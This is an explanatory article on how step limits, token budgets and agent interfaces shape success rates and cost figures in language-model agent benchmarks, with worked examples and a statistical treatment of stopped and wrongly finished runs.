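# Step limits and tool interfaces in evaluations of language-model agents

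## Steps, limits and interfaces in an agent evaluation

An agent evaluation tests what a language model can do when it works by itself with tools. The evaluator gives the model a task in ordinary language, a set of tools such as a command line or a web browser, and a limit on how long it may work. After the run, a program checks the result, and the evaluator reports the success rate, which is the share of tasks that passed. The success rate depends on the model, but also on how long the model may work and what kind of interface it uses, both of which the evaluator chooses before the run.

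### The loop inside a run

A language model takes in text, and often images, and produces text. It cannot open a file or press a button itself. A second program, the scaffold, carries out the actions that the model writes down. The scaffold also supplies the prompts and tools, records what happens, and applies the rules for stopping. According to Anthropic's January 2026 guide, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, evaluating "an agent" means evaluating the scaffold and the model together. The same model may score differently in a different scaffold.

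*Expensively Quadratic*, a blog post from exe.dev, a company that develops a coding agent, presents the agent loop in about ten lines of code. The scaffold sends the model the conversation so far. If the model's response requests a tool, the scaffold runs the tool, adds the output to the conversation and sends everything again. If the response doesn't request a tool, the loop pauses for the user. Most evaluations have no user, so the run ends there.

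A step is one pass through the loop, in which the model reads an observation and responds, and the one or more actions in its response are carried out. Many sources call this a turn or an iteration. A tool call is one operation sent to a tool, and a single step may contain several. The clearest example is batched actions, where the model writes a series of clicks and keystrokes in one response.

After the run, the checker for most tasks inspects the state in which the agent left the system, not what the agent wrote. In Anthropic's example, an agent may say that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. WebArena, a set of tasks on test websites, checks page addresses and contents, and also checks the site's underlying data to see whether an order went through. OSWorld, which covers a whole desktop operating system, runs scripts that check files,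 settings and databases.

### One ticket through two interfaces

Suppose the task is to find and close the overdue ticket in a company's helpdesk system. The helpdesk runs on ServiceNow, a platform that many companies use for IT support, and the agents receive instructions like those in *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (Bechard, Marquez Ayala and colleagues, 2026). The events below are invented, but the agents' actions are typical.

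A shell agent acts by typing commands or running programs in a terminal. To close an overdue ticket, it first queries the platform's API, the channel through which other software can read and change records, for open tickets with a due date before today. The API returns one record as text, with a number, an internal identifier and a short description. In the second step, the agent tries to set the ticket to closed but gets a syntax error because the shell parses the quotation marks in the data incorrectly, which Bechard and colleagues describe as a recurring nuisance. In the third step, the agent writes the data to a file and sends the file instead. In the fourth, it fetches the record again to confirm that the ticket is closed. In the fifth, the model reports that the job is done and calls no tool. The agent uses five steps, one of them wasted on the syntax error, and has very little text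 to read.

A browser agent acts on web pages by clicking, typing and navigating. It starts with a snapshot of the page, which for Bechard and colleagues' agent is mainly an accessibility tree, a text outline of the names and roles of the buttons, links and fields. The model picks an element, the scaffold clicks it, and the agent then needs a new snapshot because the page has changed. To close the ticket, the agent opens the ticket list, opens the filter, picks the due-date field, picks "before", types the date, applies the filter, clicks the ticket, sets the state, fills in a closing note, presses the update button, checks the ticket again and reports. That takes twelve steps without mistakes, and most of them return a whole page, including its menus.

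Nothing guarantees that the shell is the shorter way. Where a platform offers a button and no matching API request, the browser wins easily.

Two other kinds of agent matter for these comparisons. One is the fixed-tool agent, which may call only a prepared list of operations, often provided through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common format for offering tools to models. The list that Bechard and colleagues used for ServiceNow has 83 operations, including ones for listing and resolving tickets, so our ticket might take three steps. The list has no operation for ordering from the company's catalogue, so the agent has no proper way to order a laptop, however many steps it gets.

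A screen agent views desktop or phone software through screenshots and operates it with a pointer and keyboard or by touch. In *GUI vs. CLI* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the agent receives a screenshot at every step and can act only through clicks, drags, scrolling, typing and keyboard shortcuts.

The important difference between agent interfaces is how much of the system their operations can reach, and the names in the literature can be misleading about this. Zhou and colleagues compare their screen agents with "CLI" (command-line) agents, which may use the shell only to look around and to invoke prepared commands for each application. These agents must make every change to the result through such a command, so what they can do depends on a list, as it does for a fixed-tool agent, even though their name suggests a shell agent. The use of MCP doesn't show how much an agent can reach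 either, since Bechard and colleagues' browser agent also gets its 21 browser operations over that protocol.

### How runs end and what evaluators limit

A run on the ticket can end in four ways. In a correct finish, the agent closes the right ticket and reports it. In a wrong finish, it reports success just as confidently after closing the wrong ticket or filling in a form without saving it. The agent may also give up and write that it found nothing overdue or lacks permission to close anything. Finally, the scaffold may stop the agent before it finishes because it has reached a limit.

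A success rate usually counts a run as a failure whether the agent finished with a wrong result, gave up or was stopped, though these failures need quite different remedies. Extra steps do not help an agent that has already declared itself finished. They may let an agent that had half filled in a form complete the task, but they will only add to the cost of a run in which the agent spent its last ten steps clicking the same dead link.

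When a limit stops a run, Inspect, the evaluation software of the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), still scores whatever the run has produced, though according to UK AISI's *Setting Limits* the verdict is nearly always "incorrect". A stopped run can pass if the work is already done. If the limit falls just after the shell agent's third step, for example, the ticket is already closed, and a checker that reads only the database will pass the run. On a task that asks for an answer, the agent must have written the answer before the limit falls.

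UK AISI gives two practical reasons for setting limits: models get stuck on tasks they have no realistic chance of completing, and some commands take extremely long or never finish. Limits also reduce the cost of an evaluation, which may involve hundreds of tasks and several attempts at each. Sometimes the evaluator also wants to know whether an agent can finish within a limit. Anthropic gives the example of a customer-support agent that has to resolve a ticket in fewer than ten turns, because a customer will not stay for forty.

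Evaluators can limit several quantities, and Inspect supports most of them:

- Steps. Inspect counts one for each response from the model, however many tool calls the response contains.
- Messages in the conversation. This looks like a step limit and isn't one. With an opening system message, a task message and one tool call per step, a limit of 30 messages allows 14 steps. With three tool calls per step it allows seven, since each result is a message of its own.
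- Tokens, the pieces of words in which models read and write. A token budget may cover all tokens, only those that the model writes, or a weighted mix, such as a tenth of the input plus all of the output.
- Dollars, which the software works out from token counts and a price list.
- Time. Clock time includes waiting for a busy model provider, so the same 15 minutes can hold different amounts of work on different days. Inspect also offers a limit on working time, which leaves most such waits out.

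An evaluator can set more than one of these, and then the run stops at whichever it reaches first.

### Why steps differ in price

A step limit treats all steps alike, but their costs are far apart, and the main reason is that the model keeps no memory between steps. Each time round the loop, the scaffold sends it the history again. If every step adds t tokens to the conversation, the model reads t tokens at the first step, 2t at the second and nt at the nth. The sum over a run of n steps is

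t + 2t + … + nt = t · n(n+1)/2.

The number of tokens an agent reads therefore grows with the square of the number of steps. For a loop of ten cycles, the formula gives 55 times the tokens of a single pass. An online article from the Stevens Institute of Technology on the economics of agents gives a similar rule of thumb, that such a loop can use 50 times as many.

Suppose a task somewhat longer than the ticket takes a browser agent 40 steps of 5,000 tokens each and a shell agent ten steps of 1,000. The browser figure is moderate, since Anthropic's *Pricing* puts an average web page at about 2,500 tokens and a large page of documentation at 25,000. The browser agent takes four times as many steps and brings in 20 times as much new text. Counting the earlier text reread at each step, it reads about 75 times as much, 4.1 million tokens against 55,000.

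Model providers reduce the cost of all that rereading by offering caching, which stores the processed form of a text so that a later request beginning with the same text can reuse it. At each step, the model then has to process only the newest part of the conversation. As of December 2026, Anthropic's *Prompt caching* lists Claude Opus 5.5 at $4 per million tokens for ordinary input, $5 for writing to the cache, and $0.20 for reading from it. At these prices, and excluding the cost of the model's output, the two runs compare as follows.

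| | Browser run | Shell run |
|---|---|---|
| Steps | 40 | 10 |
| New tokens per step | 5,000 | 1,000 |
| Tokens read in total | 4,100,000 | 55,000 |
| Input cost without a cache | $16.40 | $0.22 |
| Input cost with a cache | $1.78 | $0.06 |

Caching cuts the browser run's cost by almost 90% and narrows the gap between the two runs from about 75 times to about 30. It makes rereading cheaper, but the cost of rereading still grows quadratically with the length of the run, so it eventually dominates again if the run is long enough. exe.dev analyzed an ordinary coding conversation and found that, by the end, cache reads made up 87% of the $12.93 total.

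The same post corrects the description of the cost as "quadratic". The cost depends on the length of the conversation times the number of calls to the model, and two conversations of equal length can differ a lot in the number of calls. By the formula, an agent that gathers 100,000 tokens in ten steps reads 550,000 in all, while one that gathers them in 50 steps reads 2.55 million.

Cache entries are also easily lost. By default, an entry expires five minutes after the start of the last request that used it, so one slow command can mean paying to store the agent's whole history again. Any change to the tool definitions empties the cache too.

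The other remedy is to shorten the history. Anthropic's *Context editing* describes a setting that replaces the oldest tool results with placeholder text once the conversation passes a threshold. Anthropic's *Compaction overview* describes compaction, which replaces older turns with a summary. If the scaffold kept only the last ten steps of the 40-step browser run, the model would read about 1.8 million tokens instead of 4.1 million, and the total would grow linearly after step ten. The drawback is that the agent can lose earlier details, such as a ticket number from step three that may be gone by step 20.

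Trimming interferes with caching, because the cache works only while the beginning of the conversation stays the same. A scaffold that dropped the oldest step at every new request would invalidate the cache each time. At the Opus 5.5 prices, the trimmed browser run would cost about $6.30, more than three times as much as the full history with its cache intact, so it is better to trim rarely and in large pieces.

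Tool descriptions also add a fixed number of tokens to every request. Anthropic puts this overhead at about 6,600 tokens for its browser tools, 4,500 for its screen tools and, on Opus 5.5, roughly 600 for a shell. In a browser, reading a page as text is fast but can take many tokens, while a screenshot is slower but usually takes fewer. Anthropic recommends text for summarising a Wikipedia article and screenshots for finding a laptop case on Amazon.

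A step limit and a token budget therefore constrain agents differently. Under a budget of 500,000 tokens, with tokens counted again each time they are reread, the browser agent in the example would run out in its 14th step, and a shell agent on a long task would last until its 32nd. Under a limit of 20 steps, both would stop after the same number of steps, but the browser agent would have read five times as many tokens.

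A result such as 60% of tasks solved within 40 steps therefore raises two questions. The first is how many of the failures were runs that the scaffold cut off, and what the success rate would have been with a limit of 20 or 200 steps. A success curve, which shows the share of tasks solved within every possible limit, answers the latter directly. The second is whether the same model, with the same tasks and checker, would have solved more or fewer tasks through a different interface, and in how many steps.

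## How a step limit changes the statistics

The success curve S(b) gives the share of tasks that an agent solves in at most b steps. Liang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *EMPIRIC*, use such a curve to compare robot-control agents. Without the factor of 100 that turns the share into a percentage, their formula is

S(b) = (1/n) · Σₖ uₖ · 1[Cₖ ≤ b].

Here n is the number of runs, uₖ is 1 if run k succeeded and 0 if it failed, and Cₖ is the number of steps the run took. 1[Cₖ ≤ b] equals 1 if the run took at most b steps and 0 otherwise. Each successful run raises the curve by 1/n at the step where it ended, and failed runs leave it unchanged. The steps in EMPIRIC are small movements of a simulated robot, up to 20,000 in a run, rather than model responses, but the formula works for any unit.

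The curve of cumulative success rate against steps can only rise or stay level. It ends at the step limit, and its height there is the success rate that the evaluator publishes. Readers often can't tell what that limit was. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) found no documented turn limit in 57 of 61 published set-ups.

An invented example shows how much the choice of point can matter. Browser agent A and shell agent B each attempt the same ten tasks once, with a limit of 50 steps.

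| Task | Browser agent A | Shell agent B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | solved at 14 | solved at 4 |
| 2 | solved at 18 | solved at 5 |
| 3 | solved at 22 | solved at 6 |
| 4 | solved at 26 | wrong finish at 5 |
| 5 | solved at 28 | solved at 8 |
| 6 | solved at 35 | wrong finish at 7 |
| 7 | solved at 41 | solved at 12 |
| 8 | solved at 47 | wrong finish at 10 |
| 9 | still running at 50 | solved at 9 |
| 10 | still running at 50 | still running at 50 |

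With a limit of 15 steps, A would have scored one out of ten and B six. With 30 steps, the scores would have been five and six, and with 50 they are eight and six. On the same runs, B looks far better at 15 steps, the two look about equal at 30, and A looks better at 50.

A limit is binding if it stops runs that would otherwise have succeeded. A limit of 30 is binding for A because it stops tasks 6, 7 and 8, which A solves when allowed 50 steps. For B, it stops only task 10, which B still hasn't solved by step 50. It is harder to tell whether 50 is binding, because no run continued past that point. A's last two successes came at steps 41 and 47, so it may well solve another task if it can continue. B has solved nothing since step 12, so a higher limit seems less likely to help it.

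### Mean steps to success

Evaluators often report the mean number of steps in successful runs as a measure of efficiency. For A, this mean is 21.6 at a limit of 30 and 28.9 at a limit of 50, even though the agent is no slower. Its runs are identical up to step 30, and the higher limit adds the successes at steps 35, 41 and 47. A low limit makes an agent look faster because its slow successes count as failures, which the mean excludes.

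Comparisons between agents have a similar problem, because each agent's mean covers a different set of tasks. A's mean of 28.9 covers eight tasks and B's mean of 7.3 covers six, with only five in common. *M-Plan* (2026), a paper on planning agents, describes a common form of this bias, in which an agent with a lower success rate may show a lower mean because it succeeds only on the easier, shorter tasks.

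This happens in real data too. *Cognitive Extensions for Dual-Process Language Agents* (Meneses dos Santos and Oliveira, 2026) tested additions, including a memory of earlier episodes, to an agent that combines a small, fast model with a larger planning model. Each version of the agent had up to 271 episodes and a fixed step limit in ScienceWorld, a text simulation of elementary science experiments. The paper groups the tasks by the length of a reference solution: up to 20 steps, 21 to 50, and more than 50.

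| Task length | Success, baseline | Success, with memory | Steps to success, baseline | Steps to success, with memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 33.0% | 46.6% | 11.8 | 10.8 |
| Medium | 11.9% | 11.9% | 20.8 | 44.1 |
| Long | 25.9% | 20.7% | 37.4 | 40.0 |
| All | 24.0% | 26.9% | 24.5 | 24.0 |

With memory, successes on medium tasks took more than twice as many steps as before, and successes on long tasks also took longer. The overall mean in the bottom row still fell slightly, because short tasks went from 43% of the successes to 56%. Based on the percentages, the baseline solved about 29 short, 8 medium and 30 long episodes, and the version with memory solved about 41, 8 and 24.

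Applying the memory version's means to the baseline's mix of successes corrects for this. The result is 27.8 steps, compared with the baseline's 24.5, so the memory version now looks slower rather than faster. Each version has only eight medium successes, so a few very long runs could account for much of the difference, and there is too little data to show that memory slows the agent down. But the half-step improvement in the bottom row is not evidence that memory speeds it up.

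The other addition was a module that checks each action before the agent carries it out and intervenes when the agent stops making progress. It raised the success rate to 41.3% and lowered the mean number of steps to 19.8. The same correction gives a mean of about 20.5, so most of the reduction remains.

### Better ways to count steps

The simplest remedy is to compare the agents only on tasks that both solved. In the example these are tasks 1, 2, 3, 5 and 7, on which A averages 24.6 steps and B averages 7.0. A takes about 3.5 times as many steps as B on each of these tasks. The ratio of the ordinary means is higher, at 3.9, because A's mean also includes hard tasks that B got wrong. However, the comparison ignores A's three extra successes, and the tasks that both agents solve tend to be the easy ones.

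*An Illusion of Progress?* (2025), a study of web agents, instead divides the number of steps in each successful run by a human reference length for that task and averages the ratios. OpenAI's Operator averaged 2.6 times the reference length, while other agents averaged about the same as the reference. This adjusts for task length, but each agent's average still covers only the tasks it solved.

Medians and upper percentiles work well if they cover all tasks and rank unsolved tasks as taking the most steps. They then show how many steps an agent needs to solve a given share of the tasks. To solve half of them, A needs 28 steps and B needs nine. To solve 80%, A needs 47, and B never solves that many. These figures don't change with the limit as long as it is high enough for the agent to reach the given share. For example, A's median is 28 at a limit of either 30 or 50. Liang and colleagues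 make this kind of comparison when they report that EMPIRIC reached a 60% solve rate in fewer steps than any baseline that reached it.

Some papers average the number of steps over all runs, including failures. *From Entity-Centric to Goal-Oriented Graphs* (2025) does this for agents that play Minecraft, to avoid rewarding a model for solving only the short tasks. *PABU* (2026) does the same for agents in several text and web environments. But this average rewards an agent for failing quickly, since an agent that gave up on every task at the first step would average one step. Liang and colleagues warn about this because their runs can end early when the agent makes an irreversible mistake, such as letting a balloon burst on the ceiling.

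Dividing the total steps of all runs by the number of solved tasks avoids that problem, because a quick failure raises the total without raising the number of solved tasks. At a limit of 50, A uses 331 steps in total and solves eight tasks, or 41.4 steps per solved task. B uses 116 steps and solves six, or 19.3 per solved task.

| Limit | A: solved | A: mean steps to success | A: total steps per solved task | B: solved | B: mean steps to success | B: total steps per solved task |
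|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 1 | 14.0 | 149.0 | 6 | 7.3 | 13.5 |
| 30 | 5 | 21.6 | 51.6 | 6 | 7.3 | 16.0 |
| 50 | 8 | 28.9 | 41.4 | 6 | 7.3 | 19.3 |

The figure still depends on the limit. A higher limit can lower A's figure, because A may solve tasks on which it had already spent steps, but it raises B's, because it only lengthens B's run on task 10. If the limit rose to 100 and A solved nothing more, A's figure would also rise, to 53.9. The figure also counts browser and shell steps equally, although their prices differ.

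*M-Plan* proposes a related measure, the mean steps to success divided by the success rate. This is 36.1 for A and 12.2 for B, less than their total steps per solved task. The two measures would be equal if failed runs took as many steps on average as successful ones, but failed runs are often longer. In *An Illusion of Progress?*, three agents took nearly twice as many steps in failed runs as in successful ones, mainly because of repeated actions and unexpected pop-up windows.

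### Stopped runs and wrong finishes

A's two unsolved tasks and B's three wrong finishes all count as failures, but the evaluator learns different things from them. When the limit stops a run, the evaluator knows only that the agent needed more than 50 steps, if it could have solved the task at all. Statisticians call such an observation censored. When the agent finishes wrongly or gives up, it ends the run itself and can no longer solve the task. Statisticians call this a competing event, meaning one that rules out the event of interest.

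We can use this distinction to work out what each agent could score with a higher limit. A could score anywhere between 80% and 100%, while B could reach at most 70%, since only task 10 is still open for B.

If every run has the same limit and nothing else interrupts it, the success curve up to that limit is a plain count and needs no correction. Censoring matters when runs stop at different points. Suppose an outage had killed A's run on task 6 at step 20, long before its success at 35. Counting the run as a failure gives A a success rate of 70% at step 50, although the agent did nothing wrong. The Kaplan–Meier method, a standard tool of medical statistics, uses the run for as long as it lasted. At every step t with a success, it takes the number of successes dₜ and the number of runs still going just before, nₜ, and estimates the share solved as

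1 − Πₜ (1 − dₜ/nₜ).

For A this gives 77%, close to the 80% of the uninterrupted runs. The method assumes that the censored run would have fared like the others still going at step 20. That is reasonable if an outage stopped the run, but less so if a spending cap did, because expensive runs tend to be more likely to fail.

*Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) applies the method to language-model agents. The event is the agent's first "claim", which ends the episode, and a run that reaches step 20 without a claim is censored. The method fits because only a claim can end an episode before step 20, so there are no competing events.

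The analysis goes wrong if the evaluator also treats runs that finish incorrectly as censored. *Statistical analysis of arthroplasty data*, a guide for researchers who study artificial joints, explains the same error with hip implants. Researchers want to know how many implants will need another operation, but some patients die first. If the analysis treats the dead as censored, it assumes they still face the same risk of another operation as the living, so it overestimates the risk.

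For B, the calculation runs as follows, with the success at step 5 counted before the wrong finish at step 5, as is usual:

| Step of success | Runs still going | Added to the estimate if wrong finishes are censored | Actual share added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10 | 10.0% | 10% |
| 5 | 9 | 10.0% | 10% |
| 6 | 7 | 11.4% | 10% |
| 8 | 5 | 13.7% | 10% |
| 9 | 4 | 13.7% | 10% |
| 12 | 2 | 20.6% | 10% |
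| Total | | 79.4% | 60% |

Each time B finishes a task wrongly, the method redistributes that task's weight among the runs still in progress, as though B could still solve it. By step 12, a single success counts as two tasks. The resulting estimate of 79% would put B level with A, although B solved only six tasks out of ten.

The 79% estimates how often B would succeed if it never stopped with a wrong result and solved those tasks at the same rate as the rest. According to *Safety analysis of new medications in clinical trials*, Kaplan–Meier describes the risk of an event "as if nothing else could happen before", whereas the Aalen–Johansen method estimates the share of patients who will actually experience it. The 79% might interest a developer who plans to add a check on B's answers, but it is wrong as a success rate. The Aalen–Johansen method multiplies the share of all runs still going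 at a step by the fraction of them that succeed at that step, which adds 10% each time and gives 60%.

### Progress over the whole run

A whole curve is awkward to put in a table of results. *TIDE* (2026), a set of measures for diagnosing agent runs, condenses it into one number, the area under the curve up to a chosen horizon T:

AUV = (1/T) · Σ (Pₜ + Pₜ₊₁)/2, summed from t = 0 to T − 1.

Pₜ is the share of tasks solved within t steps, the same quantity as S(t). AUV ("area under variation") is the average height of the curve, so an agent that solves its tasks early scores higher than one that solves the same number late. AUV is approximately 1 − m/T, where m is the mean number of steps before success, with each unsolved task counted as T steps.

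On AlfWorld, a set of household tasks in text form, two models from 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2, both solved 80.7% of the tasks. Their areas were 62.9% and 59.0%, so Gemini solved its tasks sooner on average, a difference that the success rate alone doesn't show.

The area mixes speed with eventual success, however, and the weight of each depends on the horizon T. It is therefore useful alongside the success rate but a poor substitute for it. With T = 50, A scores 0.35 and B 0.52, although A solves more tasks. With T = 100, and assuming that neither agent solves anything further, A scores 0.57 and B 0.56. *TIDE* sets T for each environment at about the point where the agents' curves flatten, from 15 steps on the simulated shopping site WebShop to 60 on AlfWorld. That is sensible, but the area can still favor the agent that solves fewer tasks. On WebShop, gpt-oss-120b solved 26.2%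 of the tasks and the much smaller GLM-4-9B-Chat only 16.4%, yet GLM had the slightly larger area, 11.5% against 11.1%.

*TIDE* also measures how much of a run an agent spends in loops, where it returns to an earlier state and repeats the same actions. The measure helps readers judge whether a limit is binding, since a run that the scaffold stops mid-loop was probably not about to succeed. In recorded runs on OSWorld's desktop tasks, the screen agent UI-TARS-72B-DPO had an area of 26.3% on runs without loops and 5.3% on runs with them. Some of that gap may arise because hard tasks cause both loops and failures.

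### Cutting a run short or running it again

The scores for A and B at limits of 15 and 30 came from truncating runs that had a limit of 50. An evaluator could also rerun both agents with a limit of 15. Let S_L(b) be the share of tasks solved within b steps when the actual limit is L. Truncating the long runs gives S₅₀(15), and rerunning the agents gives S₁₅(15). Chance aside, the two are equal only if the agent behaves the same way in its first 15 steps under either limit.

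Cutting one run at several points takes less compute than starting a fresh run for each limit, since one run per task yields the whole curve. It also removes a source of noise, because fresh runs can differ by chance. *LLM Complexity* (2026) uses cutting for this reason in a study of reasoning without tools. The model writes one trace of up to 16,000 tokens for each problem, and the researchers cut the trace at various lengths and ask for an answer based on the part that remains.

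That last request matters because work can be good enough before the agent declares it finished. The shell agent, for example, closed the helpdesk ticket two steps before reporting success. A curve based on the length of finished runs misses such early passes. To catch them, the evaluator has to save the state of the system during the run and score it at each cut-off, as Zhao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) did in *SceneActBench* for agents that build and edit 3D scenes.

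Cutting long runs short to estimate results under a smaller limit fails when the agent is told its limit. Some scaffolds tell the model how many turns remain, and some researchers train models to use that information. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) includes both the initial and the remaining budget in the text the agent reads at each step. *AdaTurn* (2026) trains an agent to answer questions about images and tells it the maximum number of turns. With a large budget, the agent can use extra turns for checking, and with a small one it learns to shorten the search and answer from partial evidence. Special training isn't always necessary. *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (2025) kept Gemini 2.5 Pro updated on its remaining budget during hard web-search questions, and the model chose different strategies when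 the budget was high and when it was low. Without those updates, the agent searched by brute force until it had used up its resources.

If A knew it had only 15 steps, it might skip its usual look around each site and solve three tasks, rather than the one it solves when its 50-step runs are cut off at step 15. If B knew it had 50 steps, it could use some of them to check its results and correct a few of its wrong finishes, and its curve would then start to rise later and end higher. For agents that adapt to the limit, S₅₀(15) describes the first 15 steps of an agent planning for 50, so the evaluator needs new runs at each limit to learn how they perform under it.

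## Web, office and 3D tasks run under several step limits

Several research groups have tested the same agent on the same tasks under two or more step limits, and the effect of raising the limit varied widely. In *Odysseys*, Jang, Koh and colleagues (2026) raised the limit for Claude Opus 4.6 from 100 steps to 200 on long web tasks, and its success rate rose from 44.5% to 76.5%. On shorter office and data-science tasks, agents gained less than two points when researchers raised the limit from 15 or 30 steps to 50. Much of the difference comes from the length of the tasks, but the gain also depends on how many runs the lower limit had stopped and whether the agents used the extra steps well.

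### Long tasks on the live web

The 200 tasks in Odysseys take place on real websites, usually several per task. Most come from the browsing histories of 248 participants. A language model combined short browsing sessions into longer tasks or expanded single sessions, and the researchers reviewed the results. In one task, the agent must make a spreadsheet of exactly ten New York surgeons who repair knee ligaments and leave each surgeon's profile page open in its own tab. In another, it must plan a tour of all 30 Major League Baseball stadiums, with a game at each, travel between them and places to stay. The agents work mainly in Chrome on a virtual desktop, using screenshots, pointer and keyboard, so they are screen agents even though the tasks are on the web.

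A checker can't read the databases of live websites, so each task has a list of 3 to 12 requirements. A second model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, judges each requirement separately from the agent's actions and screenshots. A run is "perfect" if it meets all of them. On 120 runs that people also graded, the model's verdict on whether a run was perfect matched theirs 92.6% of the time.

With a limit of 100 steps, Opus completed 44.5% of the tasks perfectly and GPT-5.4, the runner-up, 33.5%. GPT-5.4 averaged about two actions per response and Opus always sent one, so the same limit allowed GPT-5.4 roughly twice as many actions. Opus solved 97.8% of the easy tasks, 71.7% of the medium ones and only 11.0% of the hard ones, which make up more than half of the benchmark. It reached the limit on 39% of tasks. In half of the runs that met no requirements, it kept gathering information until the steps ran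 out and never produced the document the user wanted.

Jang and colleagues then ran Opus with a limit of 200 steps.

| Steps | 100 | 120 | 150 | 180 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed perfectly | 44.5% | 50.5% | 59.5% | 67.0% | 76.5% |

The paper's appendix also gives the 100-step result as 86 of 200 tasks, which would be 43.0%. The 86 is probably a slip, because the breakdown by difficulty works out to 44 easy, 33 medium and 12 hard tasks, a total of 89, or 44.5%. The three-task difference is small compared with the rise from 89 to 153.

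Between steps 100 and 180, Opus's success rate rose by about 0.3 points per step. It then rose by 9.5 points in the last 20 steps, but the step limit probably explains about half of that jump. The scaffold stopped 29 runs (14.5%) at step 200. Jang and colleagues calculate that if all the stopped runs had eventually succeeded, the rate would have been 86.0%, or 172 tasks. But adding 29 to the 153 successes gives 182, so the figures are consistent only if ten of the stopped runs had already met every requirement. Those ten would count as successes at step 200, when their runs ended. The other nine successes after step 180 came at about the same pace as before.

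The upper bound of 86.0% also means that Opus ended 14% of the tasks itself without meeting all the requirements.

The results with 100 steps gave little indication of how much Opus would gain from more steps. Jang and colleagues observed that the agents' success curves rose steadily from about step 20 to step 70 and tapered off after step 80. By then Opus had solved almost all the easy tasks but very few of the hard ones, and a curve can flatten at that stage and rise again later, as the agent solves harder tasks. If many runs are still in progress when they reach the limit, a flat curve is weak evidence that more steps would not help.

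Jang and colleagues also measure trajectory efficiency. For each task, they divide the share of requirements met by the number of steps taken, then average over all tasks. Opus scored 1.06% with 100 steps and 1.08% with 200, and they conclude that it was still doing useful work after step 100. The measure supports this, because a run that had met half of its requirements by step 100 and all of them by step 200 would contribute 0.5% both times. If the extra steps had achieved nothing, the longer runs would have contributed half as much. But runs that ended before step 100 should score about the same under either limit, and they carry the most weight in the average, so the measure is not very sensitive to what happens late in a run.

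Some of the longer runs did make little progress. On a task to plan a birthday weekend in New York, Opus spent 140 steps comparing one hotel chain's rates for every weekend in May. It filtered a list of Yankees home games but never opened the page for each game to record prices, and it used all 200 steps without writing the trip summary. On a task about the academic job market, it spent about 175 steps on a single university's graduate program and had no time left to compare it with others. In a third run, it had seven or eight pages of clinical trials open when it switched to fetching the data with a Python script. It never filled in the document and met none of the seven requirements. With a limit of 400 steps, Opus might have finished the job-market task, but in the other two runs it seems to have needed a better plan more than extra steps.

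On 76 of the hard tasks, the weaker model Qwen-3.5-9B had solved one by step 100 and no more by step 200, while Opus went from about 10% to 64.5%. Only 10.5% of the Qwen runs reached the 200-step limit, so Qwen would have solved 11.8% even if all of those had succeeded. It often switched back and forth between tabs without completing any part of the task.

### Higher limits on shorter tasks

*WORLDBENCH* (Ranaldi, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models with limits of 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 steps. The benchmark has 1,600 office tasks in seven languages, such as recording a short delivery in a pharmacy's stock ledger and leaving a note for the pharmacist. Its fixed-tool agents take one action per step from a list of operations on spreadsheets, documents, calendars and email, plus shell commands for files. A run succeeds only if the result is correct and the agent has left all other existing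 files unchanged. The second condition is demanding because every task comes with 15 to 20 irrelevant files, some with names very similar to that of the right file.

The last column of the table shows how many runs reached the standard limit of 30 steps.

| Model | 10 steps | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | Runs reaching 30 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 38.4% | 47.1% | 49.2% | 49.6% | 49.5% | 10% |
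| GPT-4o | 27.3% | 36.2% | 38.6% | 39.4% | 39.5% | 17% |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash | 21.6% | 31.5% | 34.6% | 35.8% | 36.0% | 25% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 13.2% | 21.0% | 24.1% | 25.6% | 26.0% | 34% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.1% | 10.4% | 12.5% | 13.4% | 13.7% | 52% |
| EuroLLM-9B | 5.2% | 8.9% | 10.8% | 11.6% | 11.9% | 58% |

A limit of 10 steps clearly held scores down. When the limit rose from 10 to 30, Gemini-3.1-Pro gained almost 11 points, and the two smallest models roughly doubled their scores. No model gained more than 1.9 points when the limit rose from 30 to 50.

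The tasks are short enough to explain this for the strongest model. The reference solutions contain two to five actions, not counting switches between applications and the final "finished" command. Gemini-3.1-Pro averaged 8.7 steps on the tasks it got right, well below a limit of 30.

The weakest models often used all 30 steps but gained little from another 20, so task length doesn't explain their results. According to Ranaldi and colleagues, these models spent the additional steps inspecting the same files again and making edits that didn't help. EuroLLM-9B also produced about five malformed actions per task, each of which used up a step without changing anything. More than half of its runs reached the limit, but very few were close to succeeding.

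*DSAgentBench* (Rahman, Islam and colleagues, 2026) tested a larger increase in the step limit on 275 data-science tasks. The agents operate a Linux desktop with a code editor, notebooks, a terminal and a browser, and a program checks their calculations, charts or trained models. GPT-4o solved 24.54% of the tasks with the standard limit of 15 steps, 25.45% with 30 steps and 25.81% with 50, a total gain of three or four tasks.

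About 94% of the failed GPT-4o runs that the researchers inspected used all 15 steps. But 80% of the failures came from errors in what they call grounding, which means relating the instructions to what is on the screen. In 42% of the failures, the first error came early in the run, and GPT-4o recovered from its errors in only 1.5% of cases. More steps are therefore unlikely to help an agent that is stuck on an early error, such as failing to get the terminal window to accept its commands.

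However, Rahman and colleagues raised the limit only for GPT-4o, so the result may not hold for better agents. Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 56.7% of the tasks with a limit of 15 steps. Its successful runs took a median of 12 steps, close to the limit, so it might well have solved more tasks with a limit of 30.

GPT-4o was also told to prefer the terminal whenever it would be more direct or reliable. In this test, the agent received only screenshots, without the text outline of the screen that it had in the test of step limits. Its success rate rose from 19.34% to 20.73%, again a difference of about four tasks. Only the prompt changed, not the interface, so GPT-4o still had to find the terminal window on the screen, click on it, type into it and read the output from a screenshot. The small gain therefore doesn't show how well GPT-4o would have done as a shell agent.

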